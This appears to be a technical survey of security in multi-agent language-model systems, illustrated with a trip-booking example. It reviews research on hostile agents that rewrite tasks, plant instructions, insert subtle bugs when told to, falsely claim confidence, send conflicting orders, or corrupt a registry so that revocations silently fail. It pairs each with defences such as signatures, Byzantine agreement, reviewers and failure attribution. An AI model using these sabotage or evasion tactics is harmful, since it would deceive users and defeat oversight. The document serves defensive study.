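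*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* tested an extreme version of this, where every agent does part of the task and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. Teams of four agents solved puzzles whose clues were split among them, and one randomly chosen agent was hostile. In one attack, the hostile agent rewrote the task to make itself the coordinator and told the others to send all work through it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the attack multiplied the number of handovers by 12.3 and the time by 2.7 in the runs that reached the hostile agent. Accuracy fell from 91% to 79%. In another attack, the hostile agent replaced the user's task with a different one, and every team that would otherwise have succeeded got the answer wrong.

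As a defence, the user signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents that may work on it. Each agent signs its message, which includes a hash of the previous one. The next agent can follow these hashes back to the user's original task and detect whether someone has rewritten it. Agents that checked the whole chain detected both attacks while the task was running.

Signatures don't reveal a false answer from an agent that follows the rules. In such cases, a language model reads the finished record and names a suspect. Across all attacks, the defence included the guilty agent among its suspects 98% of the time. However, the model's instructions stated that an attack had occurred, so the tests don't measure how often it would accuse an agent in an honest team. The tests also didn't include colluding agents.

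The consultant could sign a list naming the agents of the travel agency, the booking company and the payment company. This would restrict who works on the trip but not what each one receives. The hotel agent could send the payment agent the arrival time as well as the card details without breaking any rule. The consultant would also need to know every subcontractor in advance, which is unrealistic if the booking company sometimes changes its payment provider.

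### What permissions can't control

A token can allow the calendar agent to add entries, but it is hard to write one that allows a real hotel booking and blocks a false meeting that an attacker wants in the diary. In *Bounded Agents*, 18 of 609 attacks on AgentDojo tasks still succeeded, and 14 of those used a type of action that the user's own task also required. In 12 of those 14, the action was creating a calendar entry.

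Once the bookings are final, the coordinator can reduce this risk by issuing a token that allows only two entries, with fixed dates and titles. This doesn't help if the coordinator itself is corrupt, because then it writes the false entries into the token.

Permissions also stop protecting data once an authorised agent has read it. If the calendar agent returns the whole calendar, the appointments become ordinary text in the coordinator's context, and the calendar service no longer controls who can see them. The theft of social security numbers in OMNI-LEAK worked for this reason. An O'Reilly article calls this a ghost permission. In its example, an analyst's agent asks a second agent to summarise customer records, and the second agent ends up with data that no policy allowed it to see. The article's author is developing a token format to address this problem.

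A monitor can track such data only while it stays in systems the owner controls. Once the booking company's hotel agent has the card details, an expired token prevents new requests but doesn't delete the copy. So the coordinator still has to decide carefully what to send, even if every receiver's permissions are perfectly narrow.

### Identity standards for agents

The travel agency, the booking company and the consultant's software can enforce each other's limits only if they agree on how a token should describe an agent and the person behind it. Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine existing standards and token formats against eight requirements of their own, and none met all eight. Some standards tie a token to its holder but don't narrow permissions, and macaroons, which do narrow permissions, only partly tie a token to its holder.

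The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals for filling these gaps. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards instead of creating a new protocol. It relies mainly on OAuth and on WIMSE, an architecture for identifying running programs. Its authors work for companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, which sells identity software. The July 2026 draft is informational, so it wouldn't become a binding standard even if the IETF published it.

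McGuinness (2026) proposed a standard in April, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. He argues that current specifications have no consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations, so two companies could record the same chain of delegation differently. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and drafts expire after about six months unless their authors renew them, so these proposals show interest from large companies but no agreement yet.

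NIST's general guidance on "zero trust", published in 2020, recommends verifying requests even when they come from inside an organisation's own network. It fits agents well but predates those built on language models, so *Bounded Agents* adds its own rules for how permissions shrink when one agent delegates to another.

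## When does cross-checking expose a corrupted coordinator or receiver?

Cross-checking exposes a corrupted coordinator when its receivers can compare what it told them, and a corrupted receiver when someone else can check the same answer independently. Neither happens by default on the business trip, because the flight and hotel agents have no contact with each other and no two receivers do the same job. Checks on instructions can draw on a theory from the early 1980s, but checks on answers are less dependable, partly because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

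### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) deals with computer components that fail by sending conflicting information to different parts of a system. In its story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
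- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

For the trip, the coordinator is the commander, the receivers are the lieutenants, and the order is a fact they all depend on, such as the arrival date.

Suppose the only receivers are a flight agent and a hotel agent, and nobody signs messages. The coordinator tells the hotel agent that the guest arrives on 10 March. The hotel agent asks the flight agent, which replies that the coordinator told it 3 March. Either the coordinator gave them different dates or the flight agent is lying, and the hotel agent receives the same messages in both cases. If the flight agent is lying, the second condition requires the hotel agent to book for 10 March. Because the hotel agent can't tell the cases apart, it must also book for 10 March when the coordinator is lying. By the same reasoning, an honest flight agent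 must book for 3 March. So when the coordinator lies, the two honest agents book for different dates, which violates the first condition.

The agents could instead refuse to book whenever their dates differ. This would stop a lying coordinator, but it would also let a lying receiver block any trip, and the honest receiver still wouldn't know who had lied.

In general, tolerating *f* traitors without signatures takes at least 3*f* + 1 parties, including the commander. To see why, suppose a method let six parties tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by playing two parts each. One traitor among them would corrupt only two parts, so the method would still work and three generals would tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that requiring only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower this minimum.

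### Three receivers without signatures

With the calendar agent, the trip has four parties, the minimum needed to tolerate one traitor. The coordinator sends the arrival date to all three receivers, and each forwards the date it received to the other two. Each receiver then has three dates and uses the one that appears at least twice. If no date does, it follows a default rule that everyone knows in advance, which here should be not to book.

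| Traitor | Dates that each honest receiver ends up with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel agent, which claims to have been told 10 March | 3, 3 and 10 March | Honest receivers use 3 March |
| The coordinator, which sends 3, 3 and 10 March | 3, 3 and 10 March | All receivers use 3 March |
| The coordinator, which sends 3, 4 and 10 March | 3, 4 and 10 March | Nobody books |

The first two rows look the same to the flight agent, so it still can't identify the traitor. It no longer needs to, because it makes the right choice in both cases.

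This method needs many more messages as the number of traitors grows. With ten parties and three traitors, the last round alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, although the parties can combine some of them. They also have to notice when a message is missing, which requires time limits and reasonably well synchronised clocks.

### Signed orders

Signatures make the problem much easier because a receiver can no longer misreport what the coordinator told it. In the signed version of the method, the coordinator signs the date. A receiver that gets a signed date it hasn't seen before adds its own signature and forwards it to the others. After *f* + 1 rounds, all honest receivers have the same set of signed dates, and if the set contains only one date, they use it. If it contains two, the coordinator must have signed both, and the receivers apply the fallback rule.

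Cross-checking signed orders works with any number of traitors, so two receivers are enough. The flight agent shows the hotel agent an order for 3 March signed by the coordinator, and the hotel agent shows a signed order for 10 March. The two orders prove to anyone with the coordinator's public key that the coordinator equivocated. A lying flight agent couldn't produce the same evidence against an honest coordinator, because it can't forge the coordinator's signature.

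But an honest coordinator may also sign two dates if it changes its plan. Each signed date therefore needs a task identifier and a version number, and two different dates are evidence of equivocation only if both of these match. Lamport and colleagues also recommend sequence numbers, to stop a traitor from reusing an old signed order. A corrupted coordinator might still send version 2 only to the hotel agent, so the receivers have to compare their latest versions just before they book.

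### Conflicting dates on the trip

Signed orders are useful only if they reach the other receivers. Lamport and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee agreement between two loyal lieutenants who can communicate only through traitors. In one-to-many delegation, receivers can usually communicate only through the coordinator. The flight agent's signed order would have to pass through the coordinator to reach the hotel agent, and a corrupted coordinator wouldn't forward it.

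One solution is a direct channel between the receivers. They then need a reliable way to identify each other, because the coordinator could introduce the hotel agent to a fake flight agent that confirms 10 March. The consultant's signed list of permitted agents would prevent this. A direct channel also reduces privacy, but the coordinator could limit the loss by signing the dates separately from the rest of each order. The agents could then compare dates without showing each other the fare or the passport number.

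The other solution is for the consultant to sign one statement for all the receivers, such as "arrive in Lisbon on 3 March 2027, leave on 6 March, version 1". Every receiver refuses orders that lack the statement or contradict it, so the coordinator can't change the dates and the receivers don't have to contact one another. This also stops the coordinator from giving everyone the same wrong date, which the receivers couldn't detect by comparing orders because the orders would match.

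For a trip with one set of dates, the signed statement is probably the better choice. Its main drawback is that, after the calendar agent has found the dates, the consultant has to read the statement and sign it on a device that the coordinator doesn't control. Like a signed statement of purpose, it doesn't protect against a hostile owner.

MAGIQ, the design by Avizheh and colleagues, provides neither solution, because the root that the owner signs covers message budgets, not the content of instructions. The HMAC on each later message doesn't help the receivers compare orders either. The hotel agent has the key and could have computed the HMAC itself, so it can't use the HMAC to prove to the flight agent what the coordinator wrote.

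### Majority votes on answers

To check an answer rather than an instruction, the coordinator can ask several receivers the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose the question is whether a hotel's reception is open at 22:40, so there are two possible answers. If each of *n* receivers errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

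*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Suppose each receiver is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. With three receivers, exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, where 3 is the number of ways to choose the two that err. All three err with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five receivers, this falls to 5.8%. If each receiver is wrong more than half the time, adding receivers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

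A corrupted receiver changes these figures a lot because it can give the wrong answer every time. If one of three receivers is corrupted, the majority is right only when both honest receivers are right, so it is wrong 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. That is worse than asking a single honest receiver, but better than picking one of the three at random, which is wrong about 47% of the time. With one corrupted receiver among five, the majority is wrong 18% of the time.

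A corrupted coordinator that counts the votes can ignore the majority and report any result, so voting protects the consultant only against corrupted receivers. The consultant can check the coordinator too only if the receivers sign their answers and send them to the consultant directly.

### Shared errors

Real receivers are rarely independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If *N* agents are each right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between two of them is *ρ*, the share of right answers has the variance

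*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

As agents join, the variance shrinks towards zero unless the agents are correlated, in which case it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 agents reduce the variance only about as much as two independent agents would.

The effect of correlation on errors depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose that half the time all the receivers rely on one source and give the same answer, and otherwise they err independently. If each receiver is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three receivers is wrong 15.2% of the time, and adding more receivers cannot bring this below 10%.

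*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests (71 models) and 42% of the time on another (349 models). Both rates were roughly double the baselines or higher. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing receivers with more accurate ones may make their votes less independent.

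The overlap can be even larger in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. This comparison slightly favours the best single model, because an owner doesn't usually know in advance which model that will be.

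Mixing different kinds of models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers, and found that combining leading commercial models with freely downloadable ones gave the most accurate majority. But different models can't correct an error in a source that they all read. If a hotel's listing gives the wrong reception hours, three hotel agents that read it will probably all be wrong. The coordinator would learn more from one agent that asks the hotel directly.

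### Can language-model agents reach agreement by talking?

Lamport and colleagues described fixed procedures for ordinary programs. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by exchanging proposals and reasons. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and no agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. The group succeeded if all honest agents settled on a number that one of them had started with and at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds.

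Without any traitor, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Making agents suspicious also lowered success. Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions merely mentioned that traitors might exist.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Even one traitor made the success rate collapse. Most failures were runs that never finished, and the agents rarely settled on a bad number. The traitors caused these failures without equivocating, because the rules forced them to send everyone the same message.

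Each setting with traitors had only 25 runs, and these models are small, so larger ones may do better. But an ordinary program could solve the version without traitors in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. It therefore seems sensible to let models propose dates and have ordinary software check whether the receivers agree.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote could also give more weight to agents that are more confident in their answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of seven agents in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Each agent adopted the answer of a more confident neighbour, and the group then picked the answer with the highest average confidence. They measured confidence either by asking the agent or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

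The classifier version raised the agents' average accuracy from 14.3% to 100% on both arithmetic and safety questions when six "Byzantine" agents and one honest agent were all connected to one another. Average accuracy reached just 28.6% when the agents were connected only through a Byzantine central agent, the arrangement closest to delegation with a corrupted coordinator.

Zheng and colleagues point out that six traitors out of seven far exceeds the classical limit of one-third, but that limit applies to traitors that may do anything, including lie about their confidence. The Byzantine agents in their study were weaker models answering as well as they could, and the team chose ten questions per task on which strong models did well and weak ones badly. The classifier also needs access to a model's internals, which a booking company is unlikely to give the consultant.

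Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the same method against agents that always claimed full confidence. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others claim about themselves. Six times, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to three that it scores below its own, and revises its answer in light of the rest. Each group had seven agents, usually four strong, two weak and one hostile. The last row of the table shows results for four strong agents and three hostile ones.

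| Test (strong model) | Strong agents before talking | Honest majority, claimed confidence | Honest majority, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems (GPT-4o mini) | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| Common sense (GPT-5) | 83–84% | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The ranges cover different ways of connecting the agents. Relying on claimed confidence fails once an agent lies about it. Self-Anchored Consensus prevents most of this damage, but the first column suggests that the strong agents gained little from talking. On HMMT-25, they were right every time before they talked and 93% of the time afterwards. A plain vote of the seven initial answers would have been right every time, because the four strong agents formed a majority. The method helped weak agents in several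 tests, and smaller models gained more from it.

The method also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once. Lee and colleagues note that it depends on agents recognising a right answer, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. Their hostile agents only repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

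A separate panel can also score the answers. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), evaluators rate each answer on five criteria, and a program combines the ratings with a geometric median, which a few extreme ratings can't move far. In an example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when up to six corrupted evaluators joined the panel, but with seven it chose the corrupted answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. The example covered only one question, and the honest evaluators' ratings varied a lot, which makes it easier for corrupted ones to change the result.

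### Checking the finished work

When several agents contribute to one piece of work, a reviewer can inspect the result. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% when agents worked in a chain, 10.5% when they worked as equals, and 5.5% when one agent directed the others.

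Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the top agent seeing several versions of the same answer from agents doing the same subtask. The consultant's coordinator gets one answer per subtask, so the result probably doesn't apply to the trip. They also found that a faulty agent did more harm if it assigned the tasks. In one programming team, accuracy was 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager, whose instructions the programmer followed.

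They then added two safeguards to a team of three agents that wrote code in a chain. Each agent could challenge the others' work, and an additional inspector read and corrected every message. The team solved 76.2% of problems normally, 43.3% with a faulty programmer, and 75.0% with the faulty programmer and both safeguards. Without safeguards, reviewing agents could be easy to fool. In one example, a comment claiming somebody had already fixed the bug led all six systems to accept faulty code.

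In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a check at the end is enough. They instructed the programmer in a chain of agents to insert subtle bugs, and ran 164 short programming problems on ten models of different sizes. In half the tests, a reviewer read the finished code and reported any problems to another agent, which repaired the code.

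| Model | Honest programmer, no repair | Hostile programmer, no repair | Hostile programmer, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.2% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Larger models were better at sabotage and also at finding and repairing it. With the largest Qwen model, the hostile programmer lowered the success rate by 53.7 percentage points without repair and by 0.6 points with it. The reviewer ran on the same model as the saboteur, so a check can still be useful when both agents share a model. A reviewer with honest instructions can find a bug that the same model inserted on purpose, but it might miss a mistake that the model makes by accident.

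McAllister and colleagues caution that they corrupted only the programmer, that the attack didn't adapt to the reviewer, and that none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters. Bugs in a large program would probably be harder to find. Code contains most of the evidence a reviewer needs, whereas a reviewer of the trip can check that the dates match and the prices add up but can't tell from a hotel confirmation whether the room exists. If the agent that makes the final repairs is corrupted, nobody checks its work.

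### Where the classical theory fits badly

Lamport and colleagues note that voting makes a system reliable only if all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Language models often don't, so two honest hotel agents may recommend different hotels or describe the same one in different words. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that an agent can be authorised and correct and still reason differently from its peers. A coordinator that treats every unusual answer as an attack would discard many honest answers.

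Comparing meanings instead of exact text is difficult too. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that honest agents' explanations often differed from one another more than manipulated explanations differed from honest ones. A stricter output format reduced the spread among honest agents about twentyfold. This is another reason to use fixed result formats for the trip.

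Even a protocol with sound proofs can have a weak rule for unusual cases. Xu and colleagues found one in their own design, in which agents vote on whether the evidence supports a claim. If five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support", two corrupted agents could create a tie by voting "support". The published tie-break rule then settled the vote in favour of "support", and the protocol certified the result as valid. The fix, which took four lines of code, was to require a lead of at least one vote.

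The one-third limit also assumes that the number of traitors stays below a known maximum. Chu points out that the number of traitors can grow during a session as one compromised agent infects others. Agents that share a model or a memory may even fail together, so adding receivers helps only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. If one poisoned document misleads every receiver that reads it, a group of four can go from no traitors to three at once, and a group of 100 may not be much safer.

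### When each receiver has a different subtask

Voting is useless if only one receiver answers each question. The flight agent can't vote on the room price, and the hotel agent can't tell whether the consultant is free on 4 March. A hundred receivers with different subtasks protect against a false answer no better than three do. Bappy and colleagues found in recorded runs that coordinators often accept answers without a cross-check, and this may be part of the reason.

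The consultant could pay for duplicate agents, but these help with some questions more than others. Three hotel agents can vote on whether a reception is open at 22:40, but not usefully on the best price, because each may truthfully quote a different one. Duplicates also expose the consultant's data to more parties, since a second calendar agent would need access to the same diary. Only one hotel agent should make the booking, so the consultant still depends on a single agent for the most important step.

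Receivers with different subtasks can still check the facts they share. The ticket, the hotel confirmation and the diary entry should all have the same arrival date, and a short program can compare them. When only one receiver knows a fact, the consultant needs a source outside that receiver's control. For example, before anyone pays for the non-refundable flight, the consultant or a separate program could contact the hotel at an address found independently and ask whether the reservation exists.

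## Who can be held responsible, and how is a session stopped?

Holding someone responsible for a failed session means finding out who sent a message, whose decision caused the failure, and which owner answers for it. Signatures can show who sent a message. Finding the cause means investigating the whole record, and even the best current tools usually pick the wrong step when agents fail without outside interference. An owner can stop a session quickly only if its permissions were short-lived from the start, because cancelling receivers already at work often comes too late.

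### A room for the wrong week

Suppose the consultant lands in Lisbon on 3 March and finds that the room is booked from 10 March. Every agent signed all its messages. The hotel agent produces an order for 10 March with the coordinator's valid signature, which shows that the coordinator sent it.

The signed order doesn't show why the date is wrong, because it would be the same whatever the cause. The coordinator may have misread the date or copied a wrong one from the flight agent's answer. A planted invitation may have misled the calendar agent. The hotel agent itself may have slipped an instruction to change the date into an earlier answer.

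The registry records who owns each agent, so the consultant is accountable for the coordinator in the sense that its actions can be traced to them. But a stranger whose web page misled the coordinator has no registered agent and so doesn't appear in the record. In that case, who pays for the second hotel room depends on contracts and the law, and signatures are only part of the evidence.

### Can a MAGIQ message convince a third party?

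Avizheh and colleagues state that messages in MAGIQ are "publicly verifiably attributable" to the sending agent and, through it, to its owner. In their example, a hostile agent asks an honest one to write part of an attack program, and the honest agent should be able to prove where the request came from.

The coordinator signs only its opening message, which contains no request. Later messages carry an HMAC instead, made with a key that both the coordinator and the hotel agent hold. The hotel agent signs nothing. The booking company signs the limit on the agent's replies but not the replies themselves.

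Suppose the coordinator ordered a room from 3 March and the hotel agent mistakenly booked one from 10 March. The hotel agent can change the date in the coordinator's message, keep the chain value and compute a new HMAC with the key they share. It then gives the message and the key to an arbitrator, who recomputes the HMAC and finds it correct. The HMAC would also be correct if the coordinator had written 10 March, so the arbitrator learns only that one of the two agents wrote the message. The coordinator could forge a booking confirmation in the same way.

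The hash chain value in each message doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on the text.

The security proof covers a narrower form of accountability than the one claimed. In the formal model, the trusted party can name a corrupted agent whose behaviour makes the session abort. An order for the wrong week is a well-formed message that doesn't make the session abort, so this form of accountability doesn't cover it. MAGIQ therefore lets the hotel agent know who sent a request, but not prove it to anyone else.

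### The cost of signing every message

Signing every message would close this gap. With the settings Avizheh and colleagues use, an XMSS signature takes about 2.7 KB, so a request would grow from 0.56 KB to about 3.3 KB. Signing all 40 of the trip's messages would add at most 108 KB, less than the 266 KB needed to set up the three sessions.

Signing also takes little computing time. The coordinator spends 4.01 ms on its part of opening a session, including one signature, so 40 signatures should take at most about 0.16 seconds. One key can sign 65,536 messages, enough for about 1,600 such trips. The saving from HMACs therefore matters mainly for agents that exchange thousands of short messages.

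It takes less work to sign only the messages that commit someone, such as the booking order and the confirmation. Each signature should cover a hash of the conversation so far, so that neither side can later leave out an inconvenient message. The hotel agent should require the signed order before it books, because the coordinator may refuse to sign afterwards if the order turns out to be a mistake.

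Signatures reduce the consultant's privacy, since any receiver can prove to outsiders exactly what the consultant asked for. With an HMAC, the consultant could plausibly deny having made the request.

### Finding the decisive step in the logs

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step that plays a decisive role in the final failure. An error may become visible only much later, and an early error may not matter if another agent corrects it.

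The method traces the final result back through handovers and repeated details, such as numbers and identifiers. For the trip, it would start with the itinerary, find "10 March" in the hotel's confirmation, then in the coordinator's order, and perhaps in the flight agent's answer. A language model then reads the selected steps and identifies the source of the failure. In the four main test settings, the method was 1.84% to 3.26% more accurate than the best alternative and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, so its main advantage is lower token use.

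The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) credits the 2025 benchmark Who&When with first posing the task of finding both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Who&When contained only 184 failure logs, which experts labelled by hand (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). Its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know what caused each failure (*ReCast*, 2026).

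Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report the best recent results in *RecordRoute*. Their program learns which words and word fragments distinguish the decisive step from the other steps in the same run, then picks the step with the highest score. It doesn't use a language model. The table compares the program with two earlier trained methods. The natural failures come from TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

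| Method | Right step, inserted errors (Who&When Pro) | Right step, natural failures (TraceElephant) |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% |

The first column averages over agent toolkits. With all 6,257 text runs weighted equally, RecordRoute found the right step in 90.9% of them, and correctly identified the agent, step and type of error together in 77.5%.

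Part of the gap between the columns comes from run length. The runs with inserted errors average about six steps and the natural failures about 27, so a random guess is right far more often in the first case. The program also had only 218 natural failures to learn from.

Inserted errors may also leave traces, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports some in Who&When Pro. In another benchmark, it found that a classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on inserted errors, while doing worse on natural ones. A program that learns from wording seems especially likely to benefit from such traces, so 27% is probably the better guide to ordinary failures.

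*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was better at identifying the faulty agent than the faulty step. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues could identify manipulating agents almost perfectly from fuller records. The agents can also investigate one another, although in the trip example a corrupted hotel agent would be one of the investigators. In *POIROT* (2026), a group of trading agents identified the faulty one in 66.7% of 102 trials with the best model, compared with 53.9% for a single model.

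*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure. If the flight agent gave the wrong date and the coordinator failed to compare it with the ticket, correcting either mistake would have saved the trip. For now, these attribution tools are useful for suggesting where a person should look first, but an owner shouldn't refuse a payment or ban an agent based only on their output.

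### How long a corrupted receiver can continue

Suppose an attacker takes over the calendar agent at 9:00. The consultant notices after 20 minutes and needs another five to block new access tokens for the diary. If the agent renewed its token just before the block, and nobody can cancel a token early, it keeps its access for

*D* + *R* + *L*,

where *D* is the time to notice, *R* the time to block and *L* the token's lifetime.

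| Token lifetime | Access ends at | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10:25 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 9:40 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 9:30 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 9:26 | 60 |

Shortening a token's lifetime below about five minutes helps little, because most of the delay in stopping an attack is then the time it takes to notice it. A limit on requests matters more against a fast attacker. At one request per second, an agent that is allowed 150 requests finishes them in two and a half minutes, long before the consultant notices. The calendar agent needs only a few requests for the trip, so a token limited to five requests, with no renewal, would be safer than one with any of the lifetimes in the table.

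### Revoking access and cancelling work

In SAGA, owners can deactivate their own agents at the registry or block particular agents from contacting them. They can't deactivate anyone else's agent, so the consultant can't switch off a hostile hotel agent for its other customers.

Revocation mainly stops new tokens from being issued. Syros and colleagues write that a stolen token also stops working when the owner deactivates the agent, but in their protocol the receiving agent checks tokens without contacting the registry. Unless the receiving agent is notified of the revocation some other way, it will accept the token until it expires.

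MAGIQ has a similar gap. If the coordinator is corrupted, the consultant can have the registry refuse it new sessions, but sessions already open continue until they reach their limits.

Receivers already at work need a separate instruction to stop. The consultant's software has to send a cancellation to the flight, hotel and calendar agents, and each of them has to pass it on to any agent it has delegated work to. This requires a list of the trip's sessions. The consultant's software should keep its own copy, because if only the coordinator has the list, a crash or corruption leaves the consultant unable to reach every agent.

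Cancellations can also fail or arrive too late. A sensible order is to block the payment card first, which stops further spending even if a receiver ignores the cancellation, and then to cancel tasks and reverse bookings. The consultant could require a waiting period before actions that can't be undone, such as paying a non-refundable fare, but a ten-minute wait would not have helped in the example above, where the problem took 20 minutes to notice.

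### A corrupted registry

All of this assumes an honest registry. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru took over parts of SAGA's registry and carried out 16 attacks. Four of them bear directly on responsibility and stopping:

- The registry skips the identity check, so nobody knows which person is behind an agent.
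- It confirms that it has revoked an agent but does nothing.
- It applies an owner's new contact rules to a different agent and reports success.
- It hands over all of an agent's one-time keys at once, so an attacker can open sessions later without asking again.

A false confirmation removes the limit calculated above, because the corrupted agent can keep renewing its tokens. Owners can still protect their own agents by switching them off or deleting the private halves of their one-time keys, but this doesn't stop copies of a hijacked coordinator that an attacker runs elsewhere. The consultant would have to ask the travel agency and the booking company directly to block the coordinator.

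Laws and colleagues built three basic defences. The last column shows how much time each one adds to a task between two agents. The language models took 8 to 34 seconds on that task.

| Design | How it works | Requests handled, compared with SAGA | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | One trusted registry that tolerates crashes | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-BFT | Several copies must agree on every change | About 1% | 2.45 s |
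| SAGA-MON | A monitor compares requests with changes in the database | About 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| SAGA-AUD | Owners send test requests with known right answers | About 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |

SAGA-BFT is the only one of these designs that prevents false entries and refusals rather than detecting them. It needs four copies to tolerate one corrupted copy, the same minimum as in the Byzantine generals problem. The speed tests replicated only the database, so a full version would probably be slower still. SAGA-BFT also can't stop a corrupted copy from leaking owners' email addresses, because agreement on what to store doesn't control who reads it.

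A fourth design, SAGA-HYB, splits the registry into parts and uses the slower protection only for sensitive agents. When one part in ten had this protection, the average added time was 0.63 seconds, but agents in the protected part still wait about as long as in SAGA-BFT.

The monitor detected every attack in the tests, usually after a short delay. However, it has to read the registry's decrypted traffic, and the cloud operator runs it. An owner who suspects the operator can use only the test requests. An auditor might revoke a test agent, for example, and then try to contact it. If the registry cheats on a share *α* of requests and each round of *m* tests takes *δ* seconds, the expected time to detection is

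*δ* / (1 − (1 − *α*)ᵐ),

assuming that a test always reveals cheating when it occurs. With three useful tests every 15 seconds, this is about 23 seconds if the registry cheats on 30% of requests and about eight minutes if it cheats on 1%.

The formula assumes that the registry treats auditors like everyone else, and in the experiments the registry attacked all users indiscriminately. A registry bribed to ignore only the consultant's revocation of the coordinator would pass every test that other people run. After revoking the coordinator, the consultant should therefore check whether the registry still lets it contact an agent that would otherwise accept it.
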